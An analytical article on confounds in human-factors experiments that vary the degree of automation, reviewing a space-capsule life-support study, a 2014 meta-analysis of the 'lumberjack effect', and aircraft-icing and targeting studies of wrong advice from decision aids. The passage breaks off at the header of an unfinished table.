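# Confounds in experiments that vary the degree of automation

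## What these experiments vary and what counts as a confound

Human factors researchers study how people work with machines, and they have long asked how much of a job the machine should do. An autopilot or a diagnostic aid in a control room usually makes routine work easier, but researchers worry about the rare occasions when the automation stops or makes a mistake and a person has to cope. Since the early 1990s, they have built versions of the same system with different degrees of automation and compared how well people perform with each. They attribute the differences they find to the degree of automation, but this is justified only if the versions differ in nothing else that affects performance. These experiments have many possible confounds, which are differences between conditions, other than the one under study, that could produce the measured effect.

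### One aid in three versions

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 56 engineering students to monitor the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor. When an alarm comes on, the operator has to find the cause, send the matching repair order, and keep the affected subsystem stable by hand during the 60-second repair.

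Three groups each had a different automated aid for this job. The diagnosing aid only named the fault. The recommending aid also listed the actions to take, which the operator then had to perform. The executing aid showed the same diagnosis and list, then carried out every step once the operator confirmed. A fourth group had no aid. The experiment ran in five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked manually in the first and last blocks, and the three groups had their aids in the middle three.

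*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides one of the best-known schemes for describing how automated a system is. It divides the operator's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The level of automation at each stage is how much of the work the machine does. At the analysis stage, an alarm that names the problem has a higher level than one that only signals that something is wrong. At the stage of selecting an action, a machine may offer options, pick one and go ahead unless the operator objects, or decide alone.

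Degree of automation (DOA) folds stages and levels into one ranking. The researchers who later pooled 18 of these experiments, and found support for a trade-off between routine and failure performance, ranked the systems by three postulates:

1. A higher level of automation is more automation.
2. A later stage of automation is more automation.
3. It follows that higher levels combined with a greater number of automated stages are also more automation.

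All three carry the same condition, that every other factor is equal between the systems.

The capsule aids are easy to rank because each does everything the one below it does and something more. If a stage is coded 1 when the aid takes it over and 0 when it does not, in the order analysis, selection, execution, then manual work is (0,0,0), the diagnosing aid is (1,0,0), the recommending aid is (1,1,0) and the executing aid is (1,1,1). This ranking is only ordinal, so the step from diagnosis to recommendation need not be as large as the step from recommendation to execution. Some other pairs of aids cannot be ranked. For example, one aid might announce a definite diagnosis and offer no advice, while another gives a vague diagnosis and a loose list of possible repairs. The second aid reaches a later stage but at a lower level, and the postulates do not determine which of the two is more automated.

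Outside the laboratory, automation that is hard to rank by degree may be the norm. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, report that industrial plants mix protections, controllers, scripts and programs in ways that make placing them on an ordinal scale "a speculative endeavour". They also cite a US aviation report on airlines that wrote policies around a simple hierarchy of levels and then revised them, because pilots switch autopilot, autothrottle and flight director on and off in combinations that form no hierarchy. This objection concerns how far the experimental results generalize. It applies less to the validity of a comparison like the capsule one, where the experimenters designed the aids to be rankable.

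### The lumberjack effect, and what "failure" means

Most of these experiments concern the lumberjack effect, the claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. The name is usually explained by a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall." In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues attribute the worse performance to a loss of situation awareness (SA), the operator's knowledge of the system's current state and where it is heading. An operator with less to do attends to other things, loses track of the process, and is poorly prepared to respond when the automation fails.

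If pilots who have relied on an autopilot fly worse by hand than pilots who never had one, that shows a harm from automation, but not whether more automation does more harm than less. Testing that requires at least two degrees of automation, with performance measured under each both while the automation works and when it fails.

It also needs a failure of the right sort, and studies use that word for three different events. The capsule experiment happens to contain all of them:

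- The leaking valves and dead sensors are process faults. Something goes wrong in the plant while the aid works as designed.
- In the fourth block an extra fault occurred for which the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. This is wrong advice, and an operator who follows it makes a commission error.
- In the fifth block the aid was gone and the operators had to do the whole job alone. This is withdrawal, and it tests return-to-manual performance.

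Wrong advice, withdrawal of the aid and process faults place different demands on the operator. Wrong advice looks just like right advice, so the operator has to notice the error before any skill in handling faults can help. A withdrawal is obvious, and the outcome depends on whether the operator still knows how to do the job. During a process fault, the aid is working and is designed to help, so a higher degree of automation might well improve the outcome.

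Wickens and colleagues raised this last point against an experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning ran in a nuclear control-room simulator and presented as evidence against the lumberjack effect. In that experiment, a plant valve failed to close, but the computerised procedures whose DOA varied kept working. Wickens and colleagues argued that a proper test would have made the procedure system unavailable or made it err. The reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), stood by the sceptical conclusion.

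The boundary is less clear than the objection suggests. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) reviews three aviation safety events that do not fit a narrow definition, and argues that definitions can be too broad as well as too narrow. Automation can work as designed and still give wrong advice because another component has broken and fed it false data. An engineer would look for the fault elsewhere, but the operator still faces wrong advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate incorrect advice from missing advice, where the aid is still running but doesn't flag a problem it should have caught. Missing advice resembles withdrawal because it leaves the operator without help, and resembles wrong advice because it is easy to overlook.

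The type of failure can explain a difference between experiments but not between groups within one experiment, since every group normally meets the same failure. If one team tests wrong advice and another tests withdrawal, their results may disagree without either being mistaken about DOA. Manzey and colleagues found a similar disagreement within one study. The share of participants who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three aids, but after withdrawal the executing group got slightly worse on one measure of control while the other two groups improved.

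### Why other things rarely stay equal

The condition attached to the postulates is hard to meet, basically because, as Parasuraman and colleagues wrote, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". According to Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design*, it changes the feedback operators get and the structure of their tasks, and operators respond to both changes. For example, a car that keeps itself in lane may leave the driver's view of the road intact but remove the forces in the steering wheel. A comparison of drivers with and without such a system then includes the effect of the missing forces. Four differences of this kind tend to accompany changes in DOA.

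Reliability, the share of cases in which the automation's output is correct, tends to fall as the aid takes on more, because each added step can fail. Suppose an aid diagnoses 95 percent of faults correctly and, given a correct diagnosis, picks the right action 95 percent of the time. Diagnosis and action will both be right in only about 90 percent of cases. Experimenters script the errors, so they can keep reliability equal across conditions. In the capsule study, each aid was right on 18 faults and wrong on one. Even when error rates are equal, the errors may differ in how much harm they do. Someone given only a wrong diagnosis still has to plan a response and may notice along the way that the readings do not fit, whereas an aid that also carries out the repair will start the wrong one after a single click of confirmation.

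Changing the degree of automation can also change what the display shows. The recommending aid showed a list of actions that the diagnosing aid did not, and that list is also information about the fault. In other cases, people see less when there is more automation. Lee and Seppelt describe the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose electronic chart combined satellite and other navigation data into a single position. After the satellite signal was lost, the chart kept showing the ship on its intended course, and the crew did not notice the growing error for over 24 hours. An experiment with a display like that would partly measure the effect of hiding the raw data. Manzey and colleagues let every group see each raw reading with a mouse click.

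Task demands are the work left to the operator and the conditions for doing it, including time. A 2002 capsule experiment by Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed interval. People who had used the more automated aid did better after it was withdrawn, the opposite of the lumberjack effect, and they had also spent more time cross-checking the diagnoses. But only they had worked against a veto deadline, and Manzey and colleagues say this unequal time pressure, along with strong practice effects, makes the result hard to interpret. Other duties also matter because, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An experiment that gives operators nothing else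 to do may therefore miss complacency that would appear if they were busier.

Operator engagement is how far the person keeps checking, thinking and acting. It poses a more fundamental problem here because Manzey and colleagues describe their three aids as differing in how actively each kept the operator involved in managing the fault.

### Confound or mediator

If a higher DOA harms failure response by making operators less involved, then low engagement is a mediator, a variable through which DOA produces its effect. Removing a mediator makes the measured effect smaller because it takes away part of what the experiment is studying, whereas removing a confound gives a cleaner estimate of the effect.

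One way to identify a confound is to ask whether the experimenter could have changed the DOA without changing the other variable. An extra side task given to only one group is a confound because the experimenter could have left it out. If people check fewer readings because the aid now does more for them, the drop in checking is a consequence of the DOA. Many cases are less clear. A veto deadline looks avoidable, since the executing aid of 2012 waited for confirmation. Yet going ahead unless someone objects is arguably a higher level of automation than waiting for consent, and it requires some time limit. The same variable can also be a confound for one question and a mediator for another. For example, the experimenter sets reliability in a laboratory, but in a real plant it may fall as a direct result of automating a harder stage.

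Suppose that after an aid is withdrawn, an operator needs 60 seconds to deal with a fault, plus half a second for each percentage point of the readings he or she had been leaving unchecked. Users of the diagnosing aid check 80 percent of the readings, and users of the executing aid check 40 percent. Having used the executing aid adds another 5 seconds for a separate reason, perhaps rusty control skills. The experimenter also carelessly gave the executing group an extra side task, which adds 15 seconds.

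| Comparison | Diagnosing aid | Executing aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side task for the executing group only | 70 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Same tasks for both groups | 70 s | 95 s | 25 s |
| Same tasks, and both groups check 80 percent | 70 s | 75 s | 5 s |

The flawed experiment would show an effect of 40 seconds. Without the side task, the effect is 25 seconds, which is the total effect of degree of automation (DOA), meaning everything that results from swapping one aid for the other. With engagement held fixed, as in the last row, the effect of DOA is only 5 seconds, because the other 20 came from the drop in checking.

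Someone choosing between the two aids needs the 25-second figure, because real operators will check less with the executing aid unless something stops them. The 5-second figure matters to a researcher who wants to know whether DOA does any harm apart from disengagement. In this example the lumberjack effect is real and operates mostly through disengagement, so it would be misleading to report the 5 seconds as what remains "after controlling for confounds" and conclude that the effect is mostly an artefact.

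A total effect can mislead because it can be near zero when two routes have opposite effects. For example, a more automated aid might erode manual skill but also make people check more, as people in the 2002 experiment did.

Holding engagement fixed is also harder than it looks in the table. Experimenters assign people to aids at random, but people choose how much to check. Those who still check 80 percent of the readings with an executing aid are probably unusual, perhaps more skilled or more suspicious of machines. A statistical comparison of equally engaged operators from the two groups would then compare unusual people with ordinary ones, introducing a new confound while removing a mediator.

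## The pooled result from 18 experiments

Most experiments on degree of automation (DOA) are small, and their results disagree. Some found that more automation improved routine work and made failures worse, some found no such trade-off, and others favoured a medium degree. In 2014 four researchers published a meta-analysis that statistically pooled the results of 18 of these experiments, and they concluded that the lumberjack effect is real. Later disputes about the effect, including the one over the nuclear control-room experiment, mostly start from this result.

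### How the studies entered the pool

The team searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. A study qualified if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant performance measure. Wickens and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, later described a stricter rule that also required a measure of either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness (SA). The published table has no value for either in at least four of the 18 studies, so the 2014 meta-analysis evidently used the looser rule. These four studies could add to the evidence that automation helps routine work, but not to the evidence that it does harm.

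The team used the three postulates to rank the systems within each study from least to most automated, always giving manual work rank 0. One member assigned the ranks and two others checked them. The postulates could order every pair of systems within each study.

The studies measured different things, such as the time to find a fault, the accuracy of decisions or the time a value spent outside its target range. The team grouped these measures into six outcomes: performance on the main task while the automation worked and after it failed completely, performance on secondary tasks under the same two conditions, subjective workload, and situation awareness.

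### From significant differences to a correlation

The team then ranked the systems by how well people did with them. It gave two systems different ranks only if the original study had found a statistically significant difference between them (p < .05), and tied them otherwise.

Suppose an experiment compares systems A, B and C, in rising order of automation, and tests how people cope once the system is gone. C's users do significantly worse than everyone else, while A's and B's users do not differ significantly. C gets rank 1, the worst, and A and B share the average of ranks 2 and 3, which is 2.5. Kendall's tau then measures how far the ranking by performance agrees with the ranking by automation. It goes through every pair of systems and counts the pair as concordant if the more automated system did better and as discordant if it did worse:

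τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on performance)

A and B tie on performance, so that pair counts as neither. C did worse than both A and B, which makes two discordant pairs. All three pairs differ in automation and two of them differ in performance, so

τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −2/√6 ≈ −.82.

The result is −.82 whether C's users were two seconds or two minutes slower. An experiment with only two systems can only produce −1, 0 or +1.

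The capsule study's value for return-to-manual performance is an example of this. Manzey and colleagues used three measures of how well people managed after losing their aid, and two showed no significant effect of DOA. On the third, the time oxygen spent outside its target range, they found a significant difference between the executing group and the other two groups combined, but they called the evidence weak. The pooled table lists this result as −.82, one of the three most negative of the nine values for this outcome.

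The team used this coarse method because the original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so a conventional meta-analysis would have had to leave many of them out. The team could have estimated effect sizes from the overall test statistics, but a test across several conditions does not show whether performance rose or fell in step with DOA, which was the question. They acknowledged that they had few studies, that ranks cannot show whether the trade-off is linear, and that sorting effects into significant and nonsignificant may have led them to underestimate trends within a study. The method can also overestimate those trends, as the capsule value suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether these ranks can support conclusions about DOA at all, and also object that most participants were students.

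Tau is also poorly suited to finding a best point in the middle, or to ruling one out, because it measures how steadily performance rises or falls. If the middle one of three systems does best and the other two tie, one pair is concordant and one is discordant, so tau is 0, just as it would be if the systems did not differ. The team nevertheless took its results as a reason to doubt the advice that medium degrees of automation are best.

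### The overall values

For each outcome, the team averaged the taus and used a one-tailed t test to check whether the mean differed from zero in the predicted direction. Each study counts as one observation, however many people took part. For return-to-manual performance, the nine taus have a mean of −.337 and a standard deviation of about .465, so t = −.337 / (.465/√9) ≈ −2.18.

| Outcome | Studies | Mean tau | t | Published p (one-tailed) |
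|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, main task | 16 | .51 | 4.03 | .0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance, main task | 9 | −.34 | −2.18 | .031 |
| Routine performance, secondary tasks | 8 | .29 | 2.02 | .042 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | −1.28 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | −1.81 | .049 |

A negative value is an improvement for workload, because it means people felt less burdened, but a decline for situation awareness. The sixth outcome, secondary tasks after a breakdown, had only three studies, all with a tau of 0. For routine secondary tasks, the article's text gives an average of .03, but the eight values in the table average .29.

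The result for routine performance is by far the best supported. Tau is positive in 12 of the 16 studies, zero in three, and negative in one, a study of routing unmanned aircraft.

The other results are closer to the threshold for significance. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give a p of about .06 for return-to-manual performance. For SA, the t of −1.81 is almost exactly at the one-tailed threshold. The published p for workload looks like a mistake, because a t of −1.28 with 12 studies corresponds to a p of about .11. The workload results also differ sharply: six studies report less workload with more automation, two report much more, and four report no difference.

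Comparing routine and return-to-manual performance within the same study gives a better argument for the trade-off, because it avoids differences between laboratories. Eight of the experiments have a tau for both, and in seven of them the routine value is more positive. (The article reports eight out of nine, but one of those nine has no routine value in the table.) However, the routine value would also be more positive if more automation helped routine work and had no effect after it was withdrawn, so this comparison can't show by itself that a higher DOA does harm.

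### Which failures the numbers cover

The return-to-manual row of the table covers only cases where the automation was withdrawn. When operators followed incorrect advice, or missed a problem that the automation had failed to report, the team instead counted the error as a loss of SA, because the operators had not realised that the automation was mistaken.

This interpretation of what a commission error shows is debatable. In the capsule study, 18 people followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had first called up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Those 11 either did not take in the information or trusted the aid over it, and it is unclear whether "loss of SA" describes both.

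The coding also left some of the most relevant evidence out of the pooled result, namely what two experiments found about automation failures. Both experiments tested inaccurate advice. The team cited one of them, with airline pilots and in-flight icing, as support for the trade-off, but the table gives it a value only for routine performance. The other, a command-and-control experiment, also has no value for SA or return-to-manual performance.

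Manual conditions cause a further problem. Because manual work counts as rank 0, a study with a manual group can produce a strong correlation even if its automated systems do not differ from one another. The capsule study shows how. Thirteen of its 14 manual operators diagnosed the critical fault correctly, while between 36 and 50 percent of the people in each aided group followed the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the aids. Code that as manual best and the three aids tied, and there are three discordant pairs out of six:

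τ = −3/√(6 × 3) ≈ −.71.

The table's value for SA in the capsule study, −.707, almost certainly reflects the harm of having an aid at all, rather than any added harm from a more automated aid. A related experiment from the same Berlin laboratory compared a diagnosing aid with an executing aid but had no separate manual group. It also found no effect of DOA on commission errors, and its value in the table is 0. The two studies agree about the aids, but their values differ widely because the capsule study had an extra control group.

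Setting the capsule study's value to 0 as well changes the mean for SA from −.29 to about −.23 and t from −1.81 to about −1.4, which is no longer significant. The new figures are recalculated from the published table and do not appear in the meta-analysis. Other studies with manual groups may need a similar correction, but it will not always weaken the result much. Leaving out the manual group in the capsule study, for example, only lowers tau for routine performance from .91 to .82.

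Another influential value for SA comes from a study that was still in preparation in 2014, so readers at the time could not check its values against a published paper. The study appears to be the robotic-arm experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, which varied the stage of automation in routine and off-nominal scenarios. Its three values are the most extreme possible for tau, +1 for routine performance and −1 for both workload and SA.

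The team also linked loss of SA to poor performance after the automation was withdrawn. They pointed out that the two studies with the largest gap between routine and return-to-manual performance, the capsule study and one on remotely operated robots, both had strongly negative values for SA. But the Berlin experiment without a manual group has the largest gap possible, +1 against −1, and its value for SA is 0. Because the capsule study's value is also in doubt, only the robot study clearly fits the proposed link.

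### Differences between the studies

Pooling many experiments averages out chance differences between groups of participants, but it does not remove a confound that most of the experiments share. If the more automated version usually showed less raw data, or left people with less practice or more time pressure, the mean tau includes the effects of those differences. The inclusion rule did not require studies to keep all else equal, and the pool included the 2002 capsule study with the veto deadline.

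The team looked for features of the studies that might strengthen or weaken the trade-off. They considered how many tasks people had to do at once, how much practice they had, whether they were experts, and how the display showed the automated process, since a clearer display might help people respond to a failure. They also wanted to examine training in which people experience an automation failure in advance, but none of the studies had used it. The article reports no check on whether the more automated systems also made more errors or more harmful ones.

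None of the features the team could examine seemed to matter, though the comparisons were too small to show much. For return-to-manual performance, three of the nine values come from single-task experiments, with a mean of −.41, and six come from experiments with several tasks, with a mean of −.30 (again a recalculation). The values vary so widely that a comparison of three experiments with six could easily miss a real difference of moderate size. The team made the same point about displays, and declined to conclude that good displays don't help.

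These checks also compare studies with each other, but the confounds that threaten the conclusion are differences between conditions within a study. If every experiment gave its most automated group a poorer display, the display would produce part of the effect in each experiment, but a comparison of studies with good and bad displays overall might not detect it.

### The boundary between analysis and action

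Crossing from analysing information to selecting an action did seem to matter a great deal. The team picked out six studies whose systems crossed that boundary. Their mean tau for routine performance was .68, against .51 overall, although the six values in the table average .74. For return-to-manual performance, the mean was −.90, against −.34 overall.

The proposed explanation is that choosing an action oneself keeps one aware of the situation, just as people remember words they generated better than words they only read. When the machine chooses instead, people lose that benefit and are less prepared to take over. In the terms used earlier, this makes involvement a mediator. The team therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where taking over by hand is a serious concern.

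The −.90 is based on only two of the six studies, since the other four have no value for return-to-manual performance. Both come from the Berlin laboratory: the capsule study, at −.82, and the experiment without a manual group, at −1. Their mean is −.91, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

Neither study shows that the harm begins at the boundary between diagnosis and recommendation. In the capsule study, the executing group got worse, but the diagnosing and recommending groups did not. If that difference is real, it arose between recommending an action and carrying it out, one step later than the meta-analysis proposes. The other experiment compared only a diagnosing aid with an executing aid, so it cannot show which step caused the harm.

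That second experiment was also a study of sleep loss. Its 32 participants each worked one session by day and another at night, after more than 20 hours awake. People who had used the executing aid had much more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day, but people who had used the diagnosing aid did not. The three-way interaction testing this pattern had p = .05 for the time to identify a fault and p > .05 for control of the oxygen level. This result seems to be the source of the −1, the most negative value for return-to-manual performance. It may be good evidence that tired people cope badly when a highly automated aid is taken away, but it is weak support for a general claim about DOA.

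The overall result for withdrawal is significant only if the two Berlin studies are included. The nine values are −1, −.84, −.82, −.41, −.33, 0, 0, .03 and .33. Without the Berlin studies, the mean shrinks from −.34 to about −.17, and t shrinks from −2.18 to about −1.2. With seven studies, a one-tailed test needs a t of about −1.94. Like the other recalculations, this one uses the published taus and is not the team's own.

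Some of that loss is unavoidable. Fewer studies means less statistical power, and these two have some of the most negative values, so removing them pulls the mean towards zero. The −.17 is therefore not evidence that DOA has no effect after withdrawal. But the published result is fragile even with a smaller change. If any one of the three most negative studies is removed, t drops to about −1.7, short of the −1.9 needed for significance with eight studies. The t test also treats the nine studies as independent, although at least three of them used versions of the same space-capsule simulation.

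## Diagnosis or recommendation: pilots and commanders given wrong advice

The pooled evidence for a harmful step between analysing information and selecting an action came from two experiments in which people lost their aid altogether. Researchers have also tested that step by comparing how people cope with wrong advice from an aid that only describes the situation and from one that recommends what to do. Three experiments, on air defence, aircraft icing and battlefield targeting, found that wrong recommendations do more damage than wrong diagnoses. If they are right, the designer of a fallible aid has a good reason to stop at the diagnosis.

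But a recommendation differs from a diagnosis in more than the degree of automation (DOA). It puts different words on the screen, and it can be wrong even when the diagnosis behind it is right. Either difference could produce the reported effect.

### Three tasks, one pattern

In Crocoll and Coury's *Status or Recommendation* (1990), people had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them, with help from an aid that was sometimes wrong. The aid gave some people status information, meaning the identity of the target, and gave others a recommendation. Its errors did more harm to the people who had the recommendation, which is why Parasuraman and colleagues cited the experiment when they set out their four stages.

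In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied the question with pilots dealing with in-flight icing. Ice can build up on the wing or on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back of the aircraft. The two call for nearly opposite handling, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other makes things worse. When an iced wing stalls, the pilot has to lower the nose and add power. When an iced tailplane stalls, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps.

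*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the set-up most fully. It reviews the engineering programme behind the study, and Sarter is one of its authors. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The experimenters randomly assigned them to three groups of nine. One group had a status display that showed where the ice was, another had a command display that showed how to respond, and the third had no aid. The information was correct 70 percent of the time. The simulator also reproduced what a pilot would feel in a real encounter, such as shaking in the airframe or controls.

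Both groups handled the ice better than the pilots without an aid when the information was correct, and worse when it was incorrect. Sarter and Schroeder found that incorrect information impaired performance especially when pilots used command displays or faced unfamiliar icing conditions.

The third experiment comes from *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). Eighteen people used a battlefield map to pick out the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. They did this unaided and with four kinds of aid. An information aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with the data needed to compare them. Three decision aids, in order of increasing automation, gave a ranked list of options, a shortlist of the best ones, and a single best choice. The aids were right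 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in another.

Compared with unaided work, reliable advice made decisions faster and wrong advice made them less accurate. According to Manzey and colleagues, the loss of accuracy was greatest when the aid named one best choice. When the aids were 80 percent reliable, wrong advice from any of the three decision aids reduced accuracy more than wrong advice from the information aid. At 60 percent reliability, wrong advice from the information aid also reduced accuracy.

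Three teams with different tasks and different kinds of participant found the same thing, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern as a whole. Their agreement is less informative about the cause, because a weakness shared by all three designs would also reproduce the pattern.

### What a wrong answer cost the pilots

Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without an aid, about 18 percent with correct information and about 89 percent with incorrect information. These figures combine the status and command displays, so they cannot be used to compare the two. A correct message lowered the risk of a stall by 12 percentage points and an incorrect one raised it by 59, so it takes about five correct messages to offset one incorrect message.

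At 70 percent reliability the pilots got only a little over two correct messages for each wrong one. If the three rates describe comparable approaches, the overall stall rate with an aid was

0.70 × 18.08 + 0.30 × 88.89 ≈ 39 percent,

which is worse than flying without one. The aid would break even at the reliability r for which

r × 18.08 + (1 − r) × 88.89 = 30,

or about 83 percent. (Both results are recalculations from the published rates.) The break-even point assumes that pilots would react to each message in the same way at any reliability. They probably wouldn't. Pilots with a better aid would have more reason to trust it and might be even less likely to catch its errors.

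Most of the damage came from having an aid that gave wrong advice, whichever kind it was. The type of display had a smaller additional effect, estimated by comparing nine pilots with nine others. Each pilot flew many approaches, which makes the estimate for that pilot more precise, but one or two unusually trusting pilots in the command group could still shift its average considerably.

The "cost" of wrong advice can mean the drop from a group's own performance with correct advice, or the shortfall against people who had no aid. Suppose users of a status display respond correctly in 80 percent of cases when it is right and 50 percent when it is wrong, while users of a command display manage 90 and 50 percent. The drop is larger for the command display, 40 points against 30, only because that display is more useful when it is right. The two groups do equally badly when the advice is wrong.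 Manzey and colleagues describe the icing result as a drop from accurate to inaccurate advice. Bragg and colleagues also compare the displays directly and write that the status display led to fewer errors when the information was inaccurate, so the finding does not depend on how one defines the cost.

The icing pilots received wrong information on 30 percent of 20 approaches, so a typical pilot met it about six times. A lack of earlier failures therefore doesn't explain why they followed bad advice. Their situation also differed from the one that most worries people who believe in the lumberjack effect, which is a rare failure after a long run of success. Participants in the capsule study, by contrast, met only one wrong diagnosis.

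Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of properly examining the evidence. Manzey and colleagues trace the term to Mosier and Skitka (1996). People may never look for evidence against the advice, or they may have that evidence and discount it. Manzey and colleagues report that pilots in the icing experiment mostly went wrong by following the aid even though the motion cues contradicted it. The pilots felt those cues through the seat and the controls without having to look for them, so a failure to look explains less here than it would in the capsule study, where people had to click to see a reading.

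But a pilot may notice a cue without knowing what it means. Bragg and colleagues describe a survey of regional airline pilots, with 386 replies to 6,407 questionnaires, in which 93 percent said they mainly detect and diagnose ice by looking for it, although pilots cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit. The survey also found gaps and misconceptions in their knowledge of icing. The low reply rate makes the exact percentage doubtful, but the general picture fits the simulator result, in which pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases even with no aid to mislead them. Some of those who followed a wrong message may have weighed it against a sensation they could not interpret, and trusted the message because they had nothing better to go on.

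### What the recommendation left off the screen

An aid that recommends actions can show the recommendation alongside the diagnosis or instead of it. Both designs count as a later stage of automation than diagnosis alone, but they give the operator different information. If the recommendation replaces the diagnosis, an experiment that compares this aid with one that only gives a diagnosis measures the combined effect of adding advice and removing the diagnosis.

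Accounts of the icing experiment disagree about whether the command display added a recommendation to the diagnosis or replaced the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues write that it gave the icing condition as well as the recommended response. Bragg and colleagues write that pilots in the status and command groups received the location of the ice or the appropriate response, "respectively", which means the command display replaced the diagnosis. The second account is probably more reliable, because Sarter ran the experiment and helped to write that account.

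This matters because the pilots could check the advice against the way the aircraft shook. Shaking in the airframe suggests trouble at the wing, and shaking in the controls suggests trouble at the tail. A pilot who reads that the ice is on the tailplane while the airframe shakes has two conflicting indications of where the ice is. A pilot who reads an instruction to pull back has to work out which kind of icing would call for it before comparing that with the shaking, and has to do this as a stall approaches.

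The missing diagnosis is a confound by the test used for side tasks and veto deadlines, because the experimenters could have displayed the location alongside the command without making the aid less automated. The command display also spares the crew the mental step from diagnosis to action, as Bragg and colleagues point out, but skipping that step removes a chance to notice the error. This effect is harder to remove because sparing people the step is the purpose of a recommendation, so skipping it is a mediator. The experiment measured the effects of the skipped step and the missing diagnosis together.

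The missing diagnosis arguably matters little to expert pilots facing a condition they know well. There are only two possible locations, and they call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who knows the procedures can infer either the location or the command from the other, and both displays carry the same information. This argument is weaker for pilots who rarely think about tailplane stalls, and the aid's errors did more harm in unfamiliar icing conditions.

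Testing pilots with an aid that shows both the diagnosis and the recommendation would help to explain why the command group did worse. If these pilots resisted wrong advice as well as the status group did, the missing diagnosis caused the harm in the command group. If they did as badly as the command group, the recommendation itself caused the harm, perhaps because people stop reading once they have a clear instruction.

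The capsule study comes close to this comparison. Its recommending aid kept the diagnosis on the screen, and people using that aid were not significantly more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis than people using the diagnosing aid. We would expect this result if leaving out the diagnosis caused much of the harm in the cockpit.

This evidence is only suggestive. With 14 people per aid and one wrong diagnosis each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants were also students using a mouse, and they did not face an imminent stall. Still, the one experiment that kept the diagnosis on the screen is also the one that found no extra harm from recommendations.

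Everyone in the targeting experiment had the map, so people with any of the aids could in principle check the advice against the positions of the units. As the level of the decision aid rose, the display went from a full ranking of the options to a shortlist to a single choice. When the top option is wrong, the right one may still be second or third on a shortlist, where a doubtful user can find it, but a user who sees only the top option has to go back to the map and start again. Wrong advice did the most harm when the aid showed a single choice, but that display also gave users the fewest alternatives.

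Shortening the list is more closely tied to the level of automation than leaving out the location of the ice, because narrowing the options is part of what a higher level means. But a designer could highlight one choice and leave the others visible below it. Rovira and colleagues seem to allow for this when they advise designers to provide information aids, or other tools for inspecting and analysing the raw data, where decision aids cannot be fully reliable. If such tools can make up for a decision aid's weakness, then at least some of the harm depends on what people can see, and a designer can reduce it without lowering the DOA.

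### Equal error rates, unequal errors

An aid that recommends an action usually has to diagnose the problem first, so it can err at either step. Suppose it diagnoses 90 percent of faults correctly and, when the diagnosis is correct, chooses the right action 90 percent of the time. If a wrong diagnosis never leads to the right action, its recommendations are right for 81 percent of faults (90 percent of 90 percent), compared with 90 percent for its diagnoses.

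A person who always follows the aid would then follow ten wrong diagnoses or 19 wrong recommendations. Counting all mistakes in the session would make the recommending aid look nearly twice as dangerous, although its users were no more inclined to follow wrong advice. The icing and targeting experiments avoided this by setting the reliability of their aids in advance. They also reported performance separately for correct and incorrect advice, which removes the direct effect of how often the aid fails.

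Even after the trials are separated, the two aids make different kinds of errors. Suppose that people catch half of all wrong diagnoses, because these don't match the instruments, but only a third of the wrong actions that follow a correct diagnosis, because nothing on the instruments looks odd until it is too late. Users of the diagnosing aid accept five of its ten errors, or 50 percent. Users of the recommending aid accept five of its ten wrong diagnoses and six of its nine wrong actions, or 58 percent of its errors. The recommending aid seems to make people less critical, but the difference arises because some of its errors are harder to see. If people instead caught two thirds of the wrong actions, because they knew the procedures by heart, they would accept only eight of the 19 errors, or 42 percent, and recommendations would seem to make them more critical.

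The comparison also leaves out the mistakes that a person with a diagnosing aid can make in choosing the action. If that person chooses correctly 90 percent of the time after a correct diagnosis, following the diagnosis leads to the right action in 81 percent of cases, the same as with the recommending aid. The recommending aid's errors in choosing an action are therefore a disadvantage only for people who would have chosen better than the aid, such as experienced pilots in a condition they know well.

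A wrong diagnosis is sometimes harmless, because two faults can have the same remedy. Suppose a leak and a faulty regulator both require the operator to close the same valve. If the aid mistakes one for the other, an operator who believes it will still close the right valve. Suppose also that four of the ten wrong diagnoses are harmless in this way, and that the aid finds the remedy for whatever fault it diagnoses with the accuracy shown in the first column.

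| Choice of action | Wrong diagnoses with the right remedy | Diagnosis right | Recommended action right |
|---|---|---|---|
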